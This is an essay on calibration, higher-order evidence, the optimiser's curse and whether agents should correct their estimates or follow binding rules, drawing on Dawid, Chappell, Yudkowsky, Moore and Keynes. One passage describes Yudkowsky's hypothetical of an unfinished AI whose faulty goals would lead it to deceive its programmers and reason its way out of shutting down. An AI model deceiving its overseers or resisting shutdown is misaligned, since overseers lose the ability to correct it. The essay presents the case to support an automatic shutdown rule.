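"Most" has an unusual meaning here. The sequences of coin tosses in which the share of heads settles at one half also form a meagre set, because the second player can keep adding long runs of heads, but a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. Belot's result is therefore not evidence that a forecaster is likely to fail. A weaker form of his complaint still holds, because failure is possible and a coherent agent must give it probability zero.

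Others have tried to show that the problem is less serious. *Pride and Probability* shows that agents do typically, in Belot's sense, converge to the truth in several natural classes of problem, though not in all sufficiently complex ones. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) argues that the worry largely disappears if we consider large but finite numbers of observations. Considering finite numbers helps less with calibration, because the standard deviations above imply that a coherent forecaster with feedback must give at most a 1% chance to a gap of more than five points over 10,000 forecasts. Agents who give up countable additivity, a rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities, can avoid certainty about the infinite long run, but this finite bound applies to them too.

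### How a record can change an agent's estimates

The theorem is about the forecaster's final probabilities, after she has taken account of everything she knows, including her own record. She can still distrust her initial impressions, so she can be modest by changing her forecasts instead of doubting them.

Suppose an analyst predicts which companies will win contracts, and her first impression is always that her favourite has a 75% chance. She gives 90% to the hypothesis that such impressions are accurate, and 10% to the hypothesis that her favourites win only 60% of the time. Her considered probability for the first contract is then 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 60% = 73.5%. Of the first 56 favourites, 34 win. This record is about 16 times as likely if the true rate is 60% as if it is 75%. The table shows how much the record moves her, and how much it would move analysts who gave the unflattering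 hypothesis less weight at the start:

| Initial probability that the rate is 60% | After 34 wins in 56 | After 68 wins in 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 96% |
| 1% | 14% | 71% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first analyst's considered probability for the next favourite is about 65% after 56 contracts and just over 60% after 112. She has discovered that her impressions are too optimistic without ever having to regard her current probabilities as wrong. If she would bet only on favourites with at least a 70% chance, she now declines every bet that her impressions recommend. She follows that rule because it maximises expected utility by her revised probabilities.

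The third analyst has the same record and learns nothing from it. She is as certain of her own judgement as the graduate student was that he was a great economist. An agent can have such a blind spot without being vain, because its model of the world is too narrow. Dawid describes a forecaster who assumes that each day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of other days, and who considers all values of that chance equally plausible. After r rainy days out of n, she gives rain the next day a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2).

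Suppose an agent forecasts rain with a model in which every hypothesis treats yesterday's weather as irrelevant to today's. In fact, it rains on 80% of days that follow a rainy day and 20% of days that follow a dry one. Half the days in the year are rainy, so her forecasts settle near 50% and match the overall frequency of rain. But on days after rain, she still forecasts about 50% when the true frequency is 80%. An outsider could detect this error from about 15 such days. She can't detect it by updating, because none of her hypotheses allows one day's rain to affect the chance of rain the next day.

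Dawid thought that people should treat their own probabilities the way doctors treat a computer program for diagnosis, using them only while they seem to work. If a forecaster sees something her distribution made nearly impossible, such as 80 out of 100 temperatures falling above her medians, she should modify or replace the distribution. He admitted that this is incoherent, that he knew of no clear principles for doing it, and that it might not improve her forecasts. Kadane asked which finite run of results ought to persuade her, since no finite run settles what will happen in the limit. But an agent whose model leaves out the truth has no better option, since she would otherwise keep relying on a model that is wrong.

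Poor calibration discredits an agent's whole distribution, but good calibration doesn't establish any predictive skill. Somebody who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated, yet their forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Dawid later called overall calibration a minimal "sanity check" in *On Individual Risk* (2014). An agent choosing between calculating and following a rule learns more from a test that covers only the cases in which its estimate and the rule disagree.

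### Evidence about one's own reasoning

A track record is one kind of *higher-order evidence*, evidence about how reliable one's reasoning is. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, contrasts it with ordinary evidence such as an updated weather forecast. The new forecast may show that I was too confident of sunshine, but only higher-order evidence suggests that I reasoned badly from what I knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when a colleague points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. The patient's symptoms have not changed, but the doctor should be less confident and check her work. A well-rested doctor who reached the same diagnosis from the same tests would have no such reason to doubt it.

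An agent can get this kind of evidence much faster than she can build a personal record. A pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport, then notices that she is flying at 10,500 feet. At that height, a lack of oxygen can impair people's judgement without their noticing. Other pilots' mistakes in thin air give her reason to doubt her calculation, even if she has no record of making such mistakes herself.

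One way to work out how much her confidence should fall is to treat her own judgement as an instrument of known reliability, as the investor could treat her urge to sell. If she gave a proposition probability p beforehand, and her calculations are right with probability r whether or not it is true, a calculation in its favour should raise her probability to

pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)].

If a pilot is 50% confident of a conclusion before calculating (p = 0.5), and her calculations are 95% reliable (r = 0.95), she should be 95% confident once they support it. If lack of oxygen has reduced her calculations to guesswork, r is 0.5 and she should return to p. For example, if she was 80% confident before calculating, she should go back to 80%, not 50%.

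The ideal agent of probability theory would not do this. Before take-off, it would already have worked out how likely the fuel is to last given each possible gauge reading, and the state of the pilot's brain has no effect on the fuel. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* explains why treating judgements as instruments does not fully remove this conflict. The pilot can return to 50% only if the gauges alone support neither conclusion, but she had judged that they support one of them. The paper suggests separating a person's immediate opinions from those she would reach after long reflection. In forming her immediate opinions, she can then treat her reflective ones as an expert's, and stop doing so when she learns that the expert is short of oxygen.

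Higher-order evidence can also mislead. If the pilot was breathing normally and her calculation was correct, she gives up a true belief for which she had good evidence. Giving up the belief is still better on average if pilots at that height are often wrong and a mistake about fuel is disastrous.

### When one's beliefs tend to be false

*I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (Egan and Elga 2005) distinguishes learning that a faculty is unreliable from learning that it is anti-reliable. An unreliable faculty tracks the truth poorly, while an anti-reliable one tends to be wrong. By the formula above, a judgement that is right only 20% of the time should lower a probability of 50% to 20%. Someone who knew this about her judgements could reverse them and be right 80% of the time.

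In one of Egan and Elga's examples, a geologist examines the record of a colleague, Professor Z, and reasonably concludes that Z's beliefs about geology are highly inaccurate. She then finds out that she is Professor Z. Egan and Elga think she should change her opinions so that she is no longer an anti-expert. She cannot reasonably keep them while believing that they are mostly false.

Suppose an agent believes each of 100 geological claims with 80% confidence and knows that she does. Her expected number of false claims is then 100 × 0.2 = 20, even if she thinks one mistaken theory may underlie them all. She can give at most a 40% chance to at least half of them being false, because a higher chance would bring the expected number above 20. If her record convinces her that about 60 are false, she has to lower her confidence in the claims until her expected number of false claims matches.

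The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if she ascribes the errors only to her past self, her present self has no reason to revise. But she can treat her old opinions as readings from a faulty instrument, whose record gives her a reason to distrust its latest readings too. She only needs to believe that her latest opinions came from the same source as the ones in the record.

Egan and Elga's account of mere unreliability faces a similar objection. A teacher whose memory is declining may lower her confidence that a student's name is Sarah from 99% to 90%. If she then hears somebody call the student Kate, which is 20 times as likely if the name is not Sarah, her confidence falls to 31%. If she had started from 99%, it would have fallen only to 83%. The encyclopedia accepts that self-doubt makes her more responsive to new evidence, but objects that the example doesn't explain the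 initial drop from 99% to 90%. A record of how often she gets names wrong would supply the lower figure.

Real people may have to live with conflicts that an ideal agent would resolve at once. *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* (Bommarito 2010) argues that people can sometimes be more rational for counting themselves anti-experts. One reason may be that people don't always know what they believe. Christensen imagines psychologists who tell him that, like most people in his culture, he probably assigns a probability of about 1 in 10,000 to being the Messiah. He could accept their finding and still reasonably think the chance is below 1 in a million.

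### How many predictions it takes

Suppose a forecaster says 75% each time, but only 60% of the events happen. To discover this, she can test whether the share of events that happen is too low for a true rate of 75%. She accepts a 5% risk of wrongly finding herself overconfident, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the problem if the true rate is 60%. With p₀ as the claimed rate and p₁ as the true one, the standard formula for the number of independent predictions is

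n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

For a claimed rate of 75% and a true rate of 60%, the formula gives 56 predictions. She would expect 14 misses if her claim were true and about 22 if the rate were 60%, and she should conclude that she is overconfident if she counts 20 or more. The formula is approximate. An exact calculation shows that 56 predictions give her a 78% chance of detecting the problem, and that she would need 62 to reach 80%.

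| Claimed rate | True rate | Predictions needed (approximately) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60% | 56 |
| 75% | 70% | 480 |
| 1% | 2% | 790 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,000 |

A weather forecaster collects 56 results in two months, which may help explain why experienced weather forecasters are generally well calibrated. A manager who makes five important predictions a year needs eleven years to collect as many. The 56 predictions must also be of a similar kind, since an agent may be good at predicting sales and bad at predicting lawsuits. If an agent tests twenty kinds of prediction separately, she should expect about one to fail by chance. Dawid therefore preferred tests that the forecaster chooses before she sees the results.

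Predictions that share a source of error also carry less information than the same number of independent predictions. If an economist makes forecasts in batches of ten, and the outcomes within each batch have a correlation of 0.3 because they depend on the same recession, the number of forecasts required rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, to about 210.

### Outcomes that reveal little

Rare events are the hardest to learn from, and mistakes about them can do the most harm. Suppose an agent puts the yearly risk of a disaster at 0.1% when it is really 1%. A century without a disaster is only about 2.5 times as likely under the first figure as under the second, so it would be weak evidence about which is right. A disaster would be strong evidence, but it might come too late to help.

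Delayed outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose an agent gives each of many events a 75% chance of happening within ten years. After three years, every settled prediction is a success, because an event can happen early but no prediction can fail until the ten years are over. The agent's record looks perfect, even if most of the events never happen.

Dawid's theorem doesn't apply while the agent is waiting for feedback on its forecasts. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) review the mathematics in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* and conclude that without feedback, a coherent agent expects to be calibrated only under certain conditions. The agent may suspect, for example, that all its ten-year forecasts rest on the same mistaken view of economic growth. It can then be unsure of its calibration without contradicting itself.

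An agent can also look for contradictions among its forecasts before it learns any outcomes. Rain cannot be more frequent than "rain or snow". If an agent's average forecast for rain is 60% and its average for "rain or snow" on the same days is 50%, at least one set of forecasts must be miscalibrated. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) develops tests of this kind. It also shows that forecasts that don't contradict each other can still be badly miscalibrated, and that a contradiction on a single day does not prove that the forecasts are miscalibrated on average.

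The record is least informative when the agent's own actions affect the outcomes. Oakes's perverse weather is unrealistic, but a flood warning may lead people to strengthen the river banks, which makes the forecast look too pessimistic. An agent's actions can also make a bad forecast look accurate. Suppose a bank predicts that 75% of a group of struggling firms will fail, and calls in their loans. Without credit, 75% of them do fail, though only 40% would have failed if the bank had left the loans in place. The bank's forecasts look perfectly calibrated, so its record gives it no reason to stop. To discover the mistake, it would have to leave some of the loans in place, which by its own estimates would waste money.

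## Correcting the estimates or adopting a rule

An agent with a more informative record than the bank's may learn that it predicts badly. It can then *recalibrate*, correcting its estimates using its own past errors, and still choose the act with the highest corrected estimate. It can also defer to a better predictor, or bind itself to a rule and stop estimating. In principle, recalibration can't do worse than a rule, because a correct estimate already takes account of whatever makes the rule a good one, but in practice the agent has to work out the correction itself.

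### The corrected agent and the ten options

The agent with ten noisy options and a sure 1.00 averaged 0.70 when it took its estimates at face value. Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy, which *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes at length. The agent should treat each estimate as a noisy reading and combine it with a prior estimate, meaning the value it would expect such an option to have before analysing it. If everything is normally distributed, the reading should get the weight

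α = 1 / [1 + (σ_error / σ_true)²],

where the two σs are the standard deviations of the errors and of the true values. *The best cause will disappoint you*, an introduction to the optimiser's curse for people who compare charities, uses the same formula. Here α = 1 / (1 + 2²) = 1/5. The prior estimate is 0, so the agent shrinks each estimate to a fifth and takes the sure option unless the best of the ten estimates exceeds 5.

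1. An estimate of 5 lies 5 / 2.236 ≈ 2.24 standard deviations above the mean. A single estimate exceeds it 1.27% of the time.
2. All ten stay below 5 with probability 0.9873¹⁰ ≈ 0.88, so the agent departs from the rule in about 12% of cases.
3. When it departs, the option it picks is truly worth 1.16 on average. Its overall average is 0.88 × 1.00 + 0.12 × 1.16 ≈ 1.02.

Full correction therefore does only slightly better than the rule. A perfect judge would average 1.59, and the corrected agent achieves only about 3% of that judge's gain over the rule. It rarely departs from the rule, and about 43% of its departures turn out worse than the sure option.

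If the correction is right, choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate doesn't bring the curse back. One reader objected that it should, since the corrected figures are just a new batch of estimates. But when the correction is right, each corrected estimate is the average true value of the option given everything the agent has seen. The agent's choice also depends only on what it has seen, so the option it chooses is worth, on average, exactly its corrected estimate. Other readers, and Ben-Haim in his lecture notes, raised the harder problem of where the prior should come from.

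### How large the correction should be

Suppose the agent knows everything about its situation except how large its errors usually are. The true figure is 2, and the table shows what happens if the agent assumes a different one.

| Error size the agent assumes | Divides its estimates by | Departs from the rule | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 2 | 87% | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 3.25 | 53% | 0.94 |
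| 2 | 5 | 12% | 1.02 |
| 3 | 10 | almost never | 1.00 |

An agent that thinks its errors are half their real size does hardly better than one that makes no correction at all. To match the rule, it must assume an error size of at least about 1.75, so it does worse than the rule if it underestimates its errors by more than an eighth. An agent that overestimates its errors loses at most 0.02, because correcting too much leads it to always take the sure option. The rule is the correction taken to its extreme, which makes it a sensible choice for somebody who knows their estimates are poor but not how poor.

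The agent needs a long record to estimate the standard deviation of its errors. An estimate from n independent errors is typically off by a fraction 1/√(2n), so the agent needs 128 past errors to bring the typical mistake down to 1/16, at which point a mistake of 1/8 is twice the typical size. To calculate those errors, it also has to know the true values of the past options, but it will usually have seen only how one of them turned out.

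Sometimes the estimates themselves contain the information. A company that tests several versions of a product knows roughly how noisy each result is from the number of customers who saw that version. If the results vary more than this noise can explain, the rest of the variation must reflect real differences. Berman and colleagues use this comparison to decide how far to pull each result towards the average of all versions. But the method is unreliable with only ten options. The agent's estimates should have a variance of 5, of which 4 is noise, but in about 38% of samples of ten the variance is below 4. The agent would then conclude that its options do not differ at all, so it needs to pool the results of many decisions.

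People who compare charities have even less information to work with. According to *The best cause will disappoint you*, the charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13 because it doubts that the main findings would replicate. By the formula above, that factor would be right if the errors were about 2.6 times as large as the real differences between programmes. One comment on the post quotes a 2011 article by GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, who thought that explicit calculation can rarely produce reasonable adjustments, and that most attempts fall far short even when they look very conservative. If he is right, most people who recalibrate make the more harmful mistake of correcting too little.

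To correct its estimates well, the agent needs to know how their errors are related as well as how large they are. Suppose all ten estimates share a single error, like the plans for the oil field. The agent can then go wrong only in comparing the options with the sure one. Taking the estimates at face value would earn it about 1.4 on average. Dividing them by five, which was ideal when the errors were separate, would earn it only 1.04, because it would turn down many options that are better than 1.00. The right correction is to subtract the average of the ten estimates from each of them, because that average is nearly all error. This would earn the agent more than 1.5.

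Ben-Haim describes a way to choose without a prior. The agent sets the lowest result it can accept, then picks the option whose estimate could be most wrong before the result fell below that level. He measures this robustness as (estimate − requirement) / s, where s is the scale of the estimate's possible error. Suppose one option is estimated at 1.5 with an s of 0.5, and another at 3 with an s of 2. If the agent needs 0.5, their robustness is 2 and 1.25, so it should pick the first. If it needs 1.4, their robustness is 0.2 and 0.8, so it should pick the second. An agent that needs no more than 1.00 should always take the sure option, however little it knows about the alternatives. The method doesn't determine what the agent should require, and an agent that wants the best average result has no natural minimum to use.

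### Deferring to a better predictor

Suppose the agent can consult an adviser whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2. If it ignores its own estimates, halves the adviser's and compares the results with the sure option, it averages 1.21. Its gain over following the rule is then ten times what it could gain by correcting its own estimates.

The agent could do slightly better by combining the adviser's estimates with its own. If their errors are independent, the best mixture gives 80% of the weight to the adviser and 20% to the agent, and with the right shrinkage the agent averages 1.25. With equal weights it averages only 1.17, even if it shrinks the mixture correctly. People who overrate their own contribution therefore do better to defer completely. This may partly explain why the radiologists in the 2023 study gained so little from a good algorithm.

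How well deferring works depends on which adviser the agent chooses. An adviser may have a longer and more public record than the agent, and the agent has less reason to overrate that record than its own. But an agent who picks the best-looking of many advisers from short records is again subject to the optimiser's curse.

Karnofsky suggested consulting several perspectives on a decision instead of relying on one expert. In what he called cluster thinking, the agent gets a verdict on what to do from each perspective and weighs the verdicts. He thought that successful prediction systems work in a similar way. Another commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you* replied that those systems average predictions rather than weigh verdicts. The two procedures can lead to different choices. For example, an agent might give a 1% chance to a model in which a project is worth 100,000 and 99% to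 models in which it is worth nothing, when the alternative is worth 10. An agent that averages the predictions values the project at 1,000 and chooses it, while one that weighs the verdicts rejects it by 99 to 1.

The commenter is right that the success of averaged forecasts doesn't support weighing verdicts. Weighing verdicts is closer to a rule that no single model may determine the choice, however large the payoff it predicts. That rule is good if models that predict a payoff of 100,000 are nearly always wrong. If they are right 1% of the time, following the rule loses the agent an average of 990 per decision.

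### Chappell's archer

So far the rule and the correction have been competitors. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that for a competent utilitarian they lead to the same conduct. His argument concerns acts such as killing a rival or stealing for a good cause, where a quick calculation seems to favour breaking an ordinary moral rule:

1. A crude calculation, which adds up an act's most obvious consequences, doesn't reveal its true expected value.
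2. The agent knows that such calculations are unreliable and that most people who think they have found a rare exception are mistaken. This knowledge is evidence, and the agent has to count it.
3. The rule is much more reliable than the calculation that opposes it, since it became a rule because following it generally has good results.
4. Once the agent has counted all this, the expected value of breaking the rule is very negative. An agent that wants the best results will therefore follow the rule.

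Chappell compares this agent to an archer on a windy day. A naive archer misses by aiming straight at the target, so a better one aims to the side. This may look like bad aim, but she is still trying to hit the target. A master archer allows for the wind without thinking about it. Chappell says a prudent utilitarian likewise shouldn't normally even think of violating people's rights, as a prudent driver doesn't consider swerving into oncoming traffic. He insists that this isn't rule utilitarianism, because the agent still aims at the best result in each case.

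The archer's method works well if the wind is steady and she knows how strong it is. The agent in the earlier example overrated breaking a promise by exactly 2 every time. If it subtracts 2 from its estimates, it judges perfectly and gains 0.08 per case over always keeping its promises. If it subtracts only 1, it does worse than the rule by 0.10. It has to remove about two thirds of its bias to do as well as the rule.

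Chappell's fourth step also depends on the figures. Suppose an agent calculates that breaking a rule would gain 50, but such calculations are right only one time in ten, and the other nine times breaking the rule does harm worth 100. Breaking the rule then has an expected value of 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 100 = −85, as Chappell would predict. But if the agent calculates a gain of 5,000, the expected value is 0.1 × 5,000 − 0.9 × 100 = +410. An agent that applies a fixed discount for its own unreliability will therefore keep the rule in ordinary cases but break it whenever the calculated gain is large enough.

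Chappell can answer that claims of enormous gains are true less often than claims of modest ones. That seems likely, and if fewer than one in 51 of the claims of 5,000 were true, the agent should keep the rule here too. But the agent has to estimate this fraction as well, and it will have seen very few such cases. The archer also doesn't illustrate every reason for following rules. Chappell cites a list by the philosopher J. L. Mackie that includes weakness of will, and a weak-willed agent may correct its estimate perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

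### When the same faulty reasoner makes the correction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, has argued for binding rules in two essays. His 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that they would use power better than those who now hold it, and then to abuse it once they have it, because ancestors who did so left more children. A person's feeling that everyone would benefit if they took over is therefore weak evidence that everyone would. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". He proposes identifying the conduct that the bias produces and forbidding it outright, even when it seems to be for the common good. He regards this as consequentialist reasoning one level up, because the rule's results justify it.

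In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky considers the obvious reply, which is close to Chappell's view, that somebody who knows about the bias can redo the calculation and allow for it. He answers, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?"

Suppose a person's arguments for breaking a rule are as reliable as the first investor's urge to sell, which means they are right 31% of the time (odds of 4 to 9). She then checks her reasoning, and the check, which also has a reliability ratio of 4, agrees. If the check's errors are independent of the first ones, the odds rise to 16 to 9, or 64%. If the same bias affects both, the check adds nothing and the probability is still 31%, but her confidence will rise to 64%.

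The agent also has to apply the correction when it would like to make an exception. Suppose the corrected agent with the ten options sometimes persuades itself that its estimates are accurate this time, and skips the correction. If it does this in more than about 6% of its decisions, chosen at random, it does worse than it would by following the rule. An agent can persuade itself to break a rule too, but a violation of a flat prohibition is easier to notice than a correction that is slightly too small.

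The bias may be worst when the most is at stake, as Yudkowsky's example of seizing power suggests. Suppose the agent with the promises learns its bias of 2 from ordinary cases and corrects it fully. One case in twenty is a great temptation, with everything ten times as large. At that scale the usual bias would be 20, but temptation raises it to 50. The agent subtracts only 20, which leaves a bias of 30, and it loses 9.2 on average in these cases. Overall it does worse by 0.38 per case than if it had always kept its promises, even though its correction was perfect in 95% of cases.

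Yudkowsky has a separate argument about acts that usually go well but occasionally end in disaster, for reasons the agent never thought of. His main example is self-deception. A comforting false belief may do no harm for years, until the believer finds a lump and prays instead of going to the doctor. Someone who has deceived herself fifty times without trouble has no reason from her own experience to correct her estimates, so the case for a rule has to come from what has happened to other people.

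His model for a binding rule, or injunction, is an unfinished AI system that shuts itself down if it ever concludes that it should deceive its programmers. That conclusion would probably mean something had gone wrong with its goals. If the system then calculated whether to shut down, the same fault would probably lead it to decide not to, so the shutdown has to happen without another calculation.

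He adds that people who consider themselves cleverer than their ethics always seem to argue for less strictness, whereas he has had to make his own ethics stricter than what he was taught. Honest corrections should sometimes make a person's ethics stricter, so this pattern suggests that the arguments may be biased. But it is only his impression of the people who brought him proposals, and someone who had decided to be stricter would have had little reason to ask him.

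Yudkowsky isn't sure he can endorse injunctions that hold in all circumstances. In 1944, Norwegian saboteurs boarded a ferry carrying heavy water for the German nuclear programme. The watchman found them but let them go on because they told him they were escaping the Gestapo. They didn't warn him, and eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he still can't bring himself to condemn the saboteurs. He also wouldn't impose his rule against harmful means on a society of AI systems whose estimates were well calibrated, because the rule exists to offset a human bias.

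### Biases in favour of keeping the rule

Distrust of one's own reasoning supports adopting a rule only if that reasoning tends to err in favour of breaking the rule. Yudkowsky accepts this, and imagines creatures who overestimate the harm their self-interested acts do to others and would stop breathing for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. They would need the opposite rule, telling them to do what benefits themselves even when it seems to harm the group.

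Real people have biases towards keeping rules as well as towards breaking them. An engineer who has promised confidentiality and then learns of a dangerous defect has selfish reasons to keep her promise. She keeps her job, avoids a quarrel and can still think of herself as someone who keeps her word. Others rarely blame a person for following a rule, which may be why the bail judges in Albright's study became more lenient when an algorithm recommended leniency. Omission bias, as in the vaccine example, also favours rules that forbid acting.

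Suppose an agent underestimates the value of breaking a promise by 1. It breaks only about 2% of its promises, although breaking them would be better in 16% of cases, and it gains an average of 0.03 per case over always keeping them. A strict rule against breaking promises would eliminate that gain without helping the agent recognize the exceptions it misses. When this agent concludes that it should break a promise, it is always right, and it should trust that conclusion more than it feels inclined to.

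An agent can also have both biases at once. *The dangers of a little knowledge* discusses people who would hand their wallet to a stranger because he threatens an astronomically large harm that they can't quite rule out. Such people are better off if they also ignore very small probabilities, although that is a mistake too when the probabilities are well founded. It may therefore be important to correct the two mistakes together. In the promises example, suppose self-interest makes an agent overrate breaking promises by 2, and fear of blame makes it underrate breaking them by 2. The errors cancel, and it judges perfectly. If it then corrects only for the fear of blame, it does worse than the rule by 0.60 per case. If it corrects only for the self-interest, it hardly ever breaks a promise and loses nearly all of its 0.08 advantage over the rule.

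It would help to know how often people who broke moral rules for a good cause turned out to be right. Yudkowsky thinks history supports the prohibitions, but the record is hard to interpret. The American revolutionaries committed treason and started a war, but most people now think of their success as the founding of a state, so it doesn't get counted as rule-breaking that went well. Failures and crimes are still called failures and crimes. On the other hand, people who robbed a bank for a good cause and were quickly caught rarely get into the history books.

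### Conditions that favour each change

Recalibration is best when the agent makes many similar decisions, learns the results soon and has no stake in the answer. It also requires that the options resemble those in its record. In simulations from *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), shrinkage stayed accurate even with very noisy data, as long as the prior matched the process that generated the true effects. When the true average moved away from the assumed one, shrinkage became too aggressive and did worse, while uncorrected estimates improved. A hybrid method did better than uncorrected estimates over the whole range, but full shrinkage did better than the hybrid when the true average was small.

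A rule can suffer even more than a correction when circumstances change. In the table below, the ten options are worth 0 on average, as the corrected agent assumes, or they have become better or worse without its knowledge:

| Way of choosing | Options average 0 | Options average 3 | Options average −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates at face value | 0.70 | 3.69 | −0.09 |
| Estimates divided by five | 1.02 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
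| Always the sure option | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The corrected agent is always the best of the three or close to it, while the rule-following agent misses most of the gain when the options improve. An agent in a changing environment therefore has a good reason to keep estimating, if it can be trusted to apply the correction.

The gain from making estimates also has to exceed the value lost in making them. In the original example, the corrected agent analyses ten options to gain 0.02, so the rule is better if each analysis loses more than about 0.002. With the more accurate adviser, estimates are worthwhile as long as each one loses less than about 0.02. If thinking takes a lot of time or effort and the agent's own estimates are poor, it should follow the rule unless it can find a much better adviser.

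Motivated reasoning is the strongest reason for a binding rule, because it biases the estimate, the correction and any later check in the same direction. A biased agent may not notice its bias, so when the rule applies can depend on something visible from outside, such as whether the agent would personally gain from the act. Courts, for example, require judges to step aside from cases involving their close relatives, whether or not the judges feel biased. This requirement also removes some judges who would have been fair.

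## Obeying a rule when an exception seems justified

Anyone who adopts a rule because they predict badly will eventually think that breaking it would be better this time, much as a judge who has to step aside from her cousin's case may be sure that she would have been fair. The agent adopted the rule because they distrusted such judgements, but this one may be right. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent then has a reason to obey or only a habit of obeying.

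### Moore's argument for always conforming

G. E. Moore judged acts by their actual results, yet he advised people never to break certain rules. His argument is in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), and it covers rules that are both generally useful and generally practised, such as those against murder and theft:

1. No rule gives the best result in every case, so breaking one will sometimes be the best act.
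2. Following a useful rule gives the better result in a large majority of cases. Any particular breach is therefore probably wrong.
3. People know little about the effects of a single act or how good those effects are. When they consider breaking a rule, they usually also want something that the breach would bring them, and this biases their judgement.
4. The rule is therefore more likely to be right than the person is to be right about having found an exception. Since nobody can know which cases are the exceptions, nobody should ever break the rule.

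Moore adds that exceptions set a bad example. Other people will notice what a justified breach has in common with ordinary wrongdoing and overlook what justified it. The person who made the exception will also find it easier to approve of the next one. He even thinks it right to punish someone for breaking a rule when breaking it was the best act.

The first step is the easiest to accept. *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* compares a moral rule to an engineer's prediction that a bridge will carry a certain load. The prediction may be very probable, but something unforeseen can always interfere. The usefulness of a rule also depends on circumstances. Moore argues that rules protecting property are useful because nearly everyone strongly desires property. In a society where certain kinds of theft are normal, one person who abstains may do no good. He therefore did not give the same advice about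 rules that people don't follow in practice, or about harmful customs.

The second step is based on the number of cases and leaves out how much is at stake in each. A few exceptions with very high stakes can make a rule harmful on average, so Moore's argument works only if "useful" means better on average.

Suppose that every case has the same stakes and the rule is right in 95% of them. The rule is then 95% likely to be right before a person looks at the case, but what she should do after looking depends on how many false exceptions she sees for each real one, as Heiner's reliability condition implies. If she recognises 80% of real exceptions but also sees an exception in 20% of ordinary cases, she should always keep the rule. If she sees one in only 2% of ordinary cases, she should break the rule when she thinks she has found an exception.

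Moore's argument therefore holds for only some people. How many is a factual question, and Moore had no figures. He wrote only that it "seems doubtful" whether a person's judgement can outweigh the general probability, which is too weak to support his conclusion that people should "never" break the rule.

Some exceptions are also much easier to recognise than others. A man on his way to meet a friend for lunch, as he promised, finds a child bleeding in the road. He needs no skill at prediction to know that he should stop and help, even if it makes him late, and he has no selfish motive for stopping. Moore could say that another useful rule, to help people in danger, also applies. But then two rules conflict, and the advice to always follow useful rules doesn't determine which to follow.

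According to the argument from bad example, the harm from making an exception can outweigh the gain, even when the gain is real. Suppose breaking one promise gains 10, and the person will make 200 more promises, each of which loses 5 if she breaks it without justification. If approving of this exception makes her more than one percentage point likelier to break each later promise wrongly, she loses more than she gained. But this loss is one of the results of breaking the promise, so if she has counted it and still finds that breaking the promise is better, the argument gives her no further reason to keep it.

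### Keynes on the far future and the single case

The economist John Maynard Keynes rejected Moore's advice as a young man at Cambridge. In his later treatise on probability, he replied to an earlier step in Moore's chapter. Moore had pointed out that acts have effects throughout an infinite future, and that people can foresee only the beginning of it. He concluded that nobody can call an act even probably right without some reason to believe that its remote effects will not generally reverse the near ones. He thought there might be such a reason, since the effects of most acts seem to become trivial within a hundred years, but he admitted that nobody had proved this.

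Keynes answered that Moore had shown only that we lack certainty, and had inferred from this that we lack probabilities. Keynes argued that if one act does more good than another in the near future, and nothing we know favours either in the distant future, the first is probably better overall. He relied here on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. He thought that Moore had been misled by the frequency theory, on which people must know what generally happens before they can call anything probable. Keynes's reply also needs the assumption that more good in one part of the future makes more good overall more likely.

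Suppose that breaking a promise gains 5 units of value within a year, and that its later effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000. The probability that breaking the promise is better overall is only 50.2%, but its average advantage is still 5. We are as ignorant of the remote effects of keeping the promise as we are of those of breaking it, so this ignorance is no reason to prefer the rule. Moore's case for obedience has to rest on the errors people make about near effects.

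Keynes gives another example in his treatise that bears more directly on the rule. A stranger might use the Post Office's statistics to estimate the probability that Keynes will post a letter without a stamp, but those figures would mean very little to Keynes himself, because he knows so much more about his own letters. Likewise, the fact that 95% of breaches are wrong is enough to judge a particular breach only for somebody who knows nothing else about it. Moore could reply that this extra knowledge is exactly what people misjudge. That is a good reply for people who often think an exception is justified when it isn't, but not for others.

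Keynes also gave Moore some unintended support. He distinguished a probability from its *weight*, the amount of evidence behind it, and was inclined to think that, other things being equal, people should prefer the act whose results they know most about. A rule that people have followed for centuries has more evidence behind it than an estimate someone has just made. But Keynes found the question perplexing and didn't know how to calculate how much difference weight should make.

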